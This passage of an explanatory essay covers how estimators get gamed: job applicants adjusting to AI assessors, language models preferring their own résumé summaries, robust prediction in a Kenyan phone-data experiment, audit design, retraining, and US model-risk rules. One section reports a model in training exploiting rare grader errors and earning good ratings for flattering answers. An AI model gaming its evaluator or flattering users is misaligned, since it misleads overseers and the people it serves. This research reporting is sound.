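In one study, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. Human assessment also distorted the answers, but by less than half as much. The researchers then advertised the same job twice on the freelancing website Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average for the AI and 4.02 for the human, a difference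 of a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment on Upwork, so the controlled studies are stronger evidence.

The participants acted on a guess that AI values analytical people. When the researchers asked them to think of reasons why an algorithm might value emotions and intuition, the effect reversed. The original effect shrank by about half when the researchers told participants that an AI would do the first assessment but a human would make the final decision.

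Such shifts could change who gets a job. If an employer selected everyone who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them would have crossed that threshold by chance, since people seldom give identical answers twice. These studies measured how people described themselves, and they don't show whether the employer would end up with worse workers.

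To study the work itself, Almog and colleagues paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures each and told them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the results. Each caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar.

| | Human grader | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Signs of outside tools | about 10% | about 20% |

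Among captions of the same length, those written for ChatGPT to grade were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. Both human and AI graders rated them lower, so the workers had not simply found something that the AI overrated. Nor were they relying on a more lenient grader, because they competed only with others who had the same one. Their greater use of outside tools, which may include AI, does not explain the lower quality, since captions written with such tools tended to be better.

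### AI-written applications scored by AI

An applicant can also have an AI write the text that another AI will score. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools were common. Several language models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, using the applicant's other details. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one and chose the stronger.

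Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 67% to 82% for the main models, after adjusting for length, tone and other features of the text. Self-preference is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one, so 67% means the model chooses its own about 84% of the time, and 82% means 91%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries.

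Some of this may be a preference for AI writing in general. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for theirs. The adjustment also can't account for everything that makes a summary good. Employers may value some of the same qualities as the models, since a study by Wiles and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that help from a writing algorithm increased hiring. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, in simulations where the model saw only the summaries.

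An applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer can benefit from this bias without knowing it exists. If the employer changes models, the advantage may shift to other applicants who are no better qualified.

### How this differs from taxes and health insurance

A model in training gets far more attempts than a restaurant owner, who gets one estimate a year, or a household in Georgia, which had to wait a year before it could ask for a new poverty score. In Raychev and colleagues' main set-up, the model wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts at every step, or about 177,000 stories in 460 steps. An error that affects one answer in 10,000 would come up about 18 times.

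The search also works without anyone understanding the rule. Medicare insurers employ people to find out which diagnoses pay, and tax advisers have to notice a pattern before they can pass it on. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI training removes this step, and that people often ignore even obvious ways to improve a result, whereas a model in training does not. Honesty or the fear of a fine may stop a restaurant owner from hiding seats, but neither restrains a training process.

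Unlike a tax office, developers control the system being measured, so they can stop training at the peak or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They can also keep every answer and have people grade it again months later, whereas a restaurant's past turnover can be impossible to establish if the owner has lost the books.

Regrading finds only errors that the human graders don't share. Earlier research cited in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found that people also rate longer summaries more highly, and many users gave good ratings to flattering answers. For medical or legal questions, the developer needs graders expert enough to recognise when a confident answer is wrong. These graders cost much more than students who grade captions.

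## Ways to make an estimator harder to exploit

Audits find an estimator's errors only after somebody has profited from them. An operator can also reduce in advance what people can gain from exploiting the estimator, by choosing inputs and weights based on how those being measured are likely to respond.

### Giving less weight to inputs that are easy to change

Dropping every input that people can easily change is the simplest approach, but it may discard useful information, and people can change almost any input with some effort or expense. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) keeps easily changed inputs but adjusts their weights according to how easily people can change them.

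Suppose an operator estimates a true value T as α + βx, where x is some behaviour, and pays people the estimate. A person then gains β for each unit they add to x. If adding m units costs (c/2)m², the best choice is

m = β/c

The restaurant owners who each hid two seats made the same calculation in the other direction.

An ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimise the average of (T − α − βx)², where x is what people did before anyone paid them for it. The robust method minimises

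average of (T − α − β(x + β/c))²

Here β is both the weight on the behaviour and the incentive to change it. If c is very large, nobody responds and the two methods give the same answer. They also agree if c is the same for everyone, so the weights have to change only when some people find manipulation easier than others.

### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on 1,557 adults recruited in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya already used phone data to decide on loans, and an estimated 27% of adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how people used their phones and paid weekly rewards. There were three kinds of week:

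1. In control weeks, everyone who uploaded their data received a fixed payment. This showed how people normally used their phones.
2. In simple weeks, the app paid a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change it.
3. In complex weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had some characteristic, such as a high income. Some faced an ordinary rule and others a robust one, chosen at random. Some saw the weights and a calculator, while others saw only the goal.

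An extra cent per text message led people to send about 25 more texts a week, although this estimate is imprecise. An extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Manipulation was twice as easy for people at the 90th percentile of ability as for those at the 10th.

The next table shows the two rules for guessing income. The weights are in cents per action, and a higher c means the behaviour is harder to change.

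| | Cost c | Ordinary weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters but the weight on calls by only 13%.

The researchers measured the typical difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid, given the person's real characteristics. These are the results for all the goals together, in dollars:

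| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, nobody manipulates | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. When people were shown the robust rule instead, the error was 9% higher than with the ordinary rule hidden. The robust rule's error is 8 cents (2%) higher than the ordinary rule's if nobody manipulates, but 51 cents lower if people know the rule. On these figures, the robust rule is the better choice if the chance that people will learn the rule is above about 13%.

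For income alone, the robust rule's advantage when the rules were disclosed was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance. Phone data explained only about 3% of the differences in income. Even without manipulation, the rule was hardly more accurate than paying everyone the same amount, so the experiment is better evidence about how rules fail than about the value of phone data.

The incentives were also limited. Weekly payments had a floor of 50 shillings and a ceiling of 1,000, according to the appendix to a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), so someone already at the ceiling gained nothing by making more calls. People might manipulate more if a large loan were at stake, or if they had months to find easier ways to do it.

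An operator who can't run such an experiment could ask people to guess the costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, and their guesses correlated with the measured costs at 0.30. For seven behaviours used in the income and intelligence rules, the highest average guess was only about 1.5 times the lowest, while the highest measured cost was about 100 times the lowest. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

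The costs of manipulation are harder to measure once a model is in use, because people may already be manipulating the data. The operator then has to vary the rule at random. The tax office could charge 5% in some districts and 10% in others, and compare how many seats owners hide.

### Why the best weight is hard to keep

Frankel and Kartik prove that an operator should give manipulable data less weight than a fit to the data would give them. In their illustration, a weight of about 0.6 was the most accurate, but retraining returned it to 0.7. Suppose a tax office estimates a restaurant's turnover as a fixed sum plus a rate per recorded seat. Every restaurant turns over 10,000 euros per actual seat, the number of seats has a standard deviation of 20, and half of the owners hide seats, which costs them 25m² euros for m seats. The most accurate rate is then 7,700 euros per recorded seat.

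Once the owners have hidden 15 seats each, the office will be tempted to abandon this rate. A new regression on the same records would give a rate of 8,700, which would cut this year's typical error from 75,000 to 72,000 euros. But if the owners expect the office to change the rate, they will hide more seats, and the rate will end up at 8,500 with a typical error of 78,000 euros.

The office therefore has to commit to a rate, for example through a law that fixes it for several years. Such a commitment is hard to defend in public, because any analyst with the data can show that another rate fits better. It also makes the estimates less fair. At 7,700 euros per seat, the office overestimates restaurants with 20 seats by 69,000 euros on average and underestimates those with 80 seats by the same amount.

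Frankel and Kartik's argument also requires that people respond to what this particular operator does. This holds for a tax office that sets the only tax of its kind in the city, but not for a small bank that is one of many using the same credit scores. If the bank gave the scores less weight, borrowers would manipulate them just as much for the other banks, and the small bank would only lose accuracy.

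### Keeping the rule secret

The Kenyan results partly support secrecy. With the ordinary rule hidden, the error was only 12 cents higher than in the control weeks, compared with 98 cents when people saw the rule. People guessed badly when the rules were hidden, and only 38% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when people saw the weights.

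Uncertainty by itself may not deter anyone. If an owner thinks hiding a seat is equally likely to save 500 or 1,500 euros, the expected saving is still 1,000. An owner who cares only about the average will still hide two seats, while one who dislikes risk will hide fewer.

The experiment probably overstates how well secrecy would work in practice. No participant received a hidden rule for a goal after seeing a rule for that goal, and each challenge lasted only a week, whereas real borrowers have longer to learn. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. A lender that relies on secrecy may see no drift until somebody works out the rule.

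Hiding a rule can also increase errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies what it calls the price of opacity, which is the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. Let ε be the error rate with a public rule, and let P(E) be the share of people who get a different decision because the rule is hidden. Secrecy raises the error rate if

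P(E) > 2ε

Suppose a public rule gets 3% of decisions wrong, and hiding it changes the decision for 10% of people. If the decision is yes or no, each change either corrects a wrong decision or makes a right one wrong. At most 3% of people can go from wrong to right, so at least 7% go from right to wrong, and the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points.

The school that admits pupils by the number of books at home is an extreme case. When families knew that the minimum was 139, exactly those who started with at least 100 books qualified, as the school wanted. Suppose the school hides the minimum and families guess that it is 100. Those with 100 to 138 books see no reason to buy more, and the school wrongly rejects them all. If families guess 160 instead, the school wrongly rejects those with 100 to 120 books. They give up because they think they need at least 40 more, and a place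 is worth only 40 books to them.

With a minimum of 100, the result is the opposite. If the school publishes the minimum, families with 61 to 99 books buy enough to qualify, but if nobody can guess it, every decision is right. So secrecy helps a rule that assumes people won't respond, but can make a rule fail if it relies on them responding correctly. The robust rule in Kenya was less sensitive to secrecy because it mainly reduced weights and did not depend on people reaching a particular threshold.

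People also have a claim to know how an operator assesses them. If a clerk enters 55 seats for a restaurant with 50, the owner pays 5,000 euros too much and can't appeal effectively without seeing the record. Secrecy favours owners whose accountants have many similar clients and can work out the formula. The office could show each owner the recorded inputs and the estimate but keep the weights secret. That would let owners correct mistakes, although they could still learn the weights gradually by comparing estimates.

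The Italian scheme showed that disclosure need not cost the operator money, but a restaurant owner who learns how much each seat adds to the estimate can use that knowledge to pay less.

### Dividing audits between suspicion and chance

An operator who wants to catch cheats will probably audit the most suspicious cases, but those audits can overstate the average error. Suppose the tax office has identified 200 of a city's 2,000 restaurants as suspicious. Their average gap is 20% and the other 1,800 have an average gap of zero, so the true average for the city is 2%. If the office audits only the suspicious restaurants, it finds an average gap of 20%, and it would greatly overcharge the city's restaurants as a whole if it applied that figure to all of them.

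It would also miss any new kind of manipulation among the other 1,800. A model that picks suspicious cases learns from past audits, so if nobody audits a certain type of restaurant, the model gets no evidence that those restaurants have started to cheat.

Random audits avoid this problem but recover less tax. An audit of a suspicious restaurant brings in 10,000 euros on average, while a random audit brings in 1,000 and costs 2,000. The office can compromise by auditing some restaurants at random from each group and weighting each group's results by its size. The table shows this for 100 audits in one quarter, with individual errors of 20%.

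| Audits of suspicious restaurants | Audits of other restaurants | Tax recovered | Standard error of the city's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100,000 | 2.0% |
| 60 | 40 | 600,000 | 2.9% |
| 90 | 10 | 900,000 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | No valid estimate |

If the office audits 60 suspicious restaurants and 40 others, it gets most of the revenue and can still measure the average gap, though less precisely. If it audits only ten outside the suspicious group, it could easily miss a citywide gap of 10% in any one quarter.

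*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studies how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can choose audits that both bring in revenue and show how much tax people fail to pay. The IRS audits some returns at random and others because they look suspicious. In simulations, a model that learned only from the random audits recovered between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less in total than one that learned from both kinds, and its results varied more from run to run. An operator should therefore use all its audits to decide whom to audit next. To estimate the average error, it should use only audits whose chance of selection it knows, and weight them accordingly.

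In the same simulations, a model that predicted how much money an audit would recover was significantly better at choosing suspicious returns than a simpler model that predicted only whether the audit would recover more than $200. The simpler model roughly imitated part of the current IRS method, which is confidential, so the comparison doesn't show how much the IRS would gain by switching.

Moving audits away from ordinary restaurants also weakens deterrence. If the office draws 400 restaurants a year at random from all 2,000, each owner has a 20% chance of an audit. A penalty of 5,000 euros per hidden seat, including the unpaid tax, would then cancel the expected gain of 1,000 euros, assuming that inspectors find every hidden seat. Under the compromise with 40 audits a quarter outside the suspicious group, an ordinary owner's chance falls to about 9% a year, and the penalty would have to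 rise to about 11,000 euros. If the office audited only suspicious cases, no penalty would deter an owner who was sure of never looking suspicious.

### How often to recalibrate and retrain

Ordinary drift requires regular updates, but an update based on few audits adds noise. Suppose menu prices rise by 2% a year, and the office adjusts all estimates by the average gap in recent audits. The table compares three update schedules. The lag is how far prices have risen, on average, between the audits and the estimates that rely on them.

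| Schedule | Audits used | Sampling error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, from the last quarter's audits | 100 | 2% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Every year, from the last year's audits | 400 | 1% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Every quarter, from the last year's audits | 400 | 1% | 1.25% | 1.6% |

The best schedule updates often but uses a long period of data. But if prices suddenly jumped by 10%, an estimator using a shorter period would catch up sooner.

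These adjustments change only the level of the estimates, so they can't correct for seats that only some owners hide. They also erase the gap that would have revealed the hiding. The office can keep that evidence if it keeps running the original model alongside the adjusted one and charts the gap for both.

Retraining goes further because it changes the weights, so training on manipulated records builds the manipulation into the model. In the earlier example where half of the owners hide two seats, retraining raised the rate from 10,000 to about 10,200 euros per recorded seat. If an inspection campaign then ends the hiding, the average estimate will be about 2% too high, and the office will overcharge restaurants by 2 million euros a year.

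Testing a retrained model on its training data won't show how accurate it will be once people respond to it, because that data reflects their responses to the previous model. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a retrained rule had an average squared error of 1.9 on its training data and 1,491 once people responded to it.

How much past data an operator retrains on also matters. In the 2020 version of their study, Björkegren and colleagues compared retraining on the latest data with retraining on all data so far. The table shows the average squared error after people had responded to each new rule.

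| | Latest data only | All past data |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 3,961 | 3,961 |
| First retraining | 626 | 626 |
| Second retraining | 4,332 | 8.4 |
| Third retraining | 619 | 4.4 |
| Thousandth retraining | 11,612 | 2.0 |

An operator who uses only the latest data alternates between two bad rules. When people manipulate a behaviour, the operator stops relying on it. People then stop manipulating it, so it looks reliable again and the operator brings it back. Older data prevent this by showing what happened last time. The robust method reached an error of 1.9 without any retraining. Even when the researchers set manipulation costs at twice their true level and ignored links between behaviours, its error was only 10.8.

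The researchers chose this simulation to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, so real differences are likely to be smaller. When they simulated retraining with the costs measured in Kenya, the retrained rule performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

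Old data also have the disadvantage of describing old prices and habits. A tax office could use many years of seat counts to learn how owners respond to the rate per seat, and only the last year's audits to set the general level. The weights need updating less often than the level, and each change to them lets owners learn more about the formula. But keeping the weights fixed gives people more time to exploit any errors in them. In V28, for example, CMS removed diagnoses that insurers had been recording unusually often for years.

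### Rules for property and bank models

Some of these defences are legal requirements. US mortgage lenders use automated valuation models to estimate what a home is worth. Six federal agencies adopted quality-control standards for these models in 2024, and the rule took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies to lenders and to firms that securitise mortgages when they use such a model to make certain decisions about loans on a borrower's main home. They must have controls designed to

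- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against the manipulation of data
- avoid conflicts of interest
- require random sample testing and reviews
- comply with laws against discrimination.

The rule lets each institution choose its own methods. It sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum error, so two lenders could both comply even if one were much more likely than the other to notice a problem.

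What a lender tests matters as much as how often. Suppose a loan officer can choose among three vendors' models, each right on average, with independent errors of 5%, and always uses the highest estimate. The chosen values would be about 4% too high on average, or 17,000 dollars on a home worth 400,000. Each vendor could test its own model and find nothing wrong. The lender would find the error by comparing a random sample of the valuations it used with independent appraisals. If the appraisals have errors of 10%, a sample of 100 homes would measure the average overvaluation with a standard error of about 1%.

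For other bank models, US supervisors rely on guidance. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued *Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It covers model validation and monitoring, including comparisons of estimates with actual outcomes, and extends to vendor products. It describes good practice but imposes no monitoring duties, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it.

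According to KPMG (2026), supervisors can criticise a bank if weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank that monitors its credit model badly may therefore hear from its supervisor only after drift has contributed to a larger problem.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It excludes simple arithmetic, so a bank that valued restaurants at a fixed sum per seat might not have to treat that formula as a model, even though such a formula can drift as easily as a complex one.

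The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. A bank that used a language model to score loan applications would therefore find no specific advice on how to check the scores after the vendor updated the model. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems.
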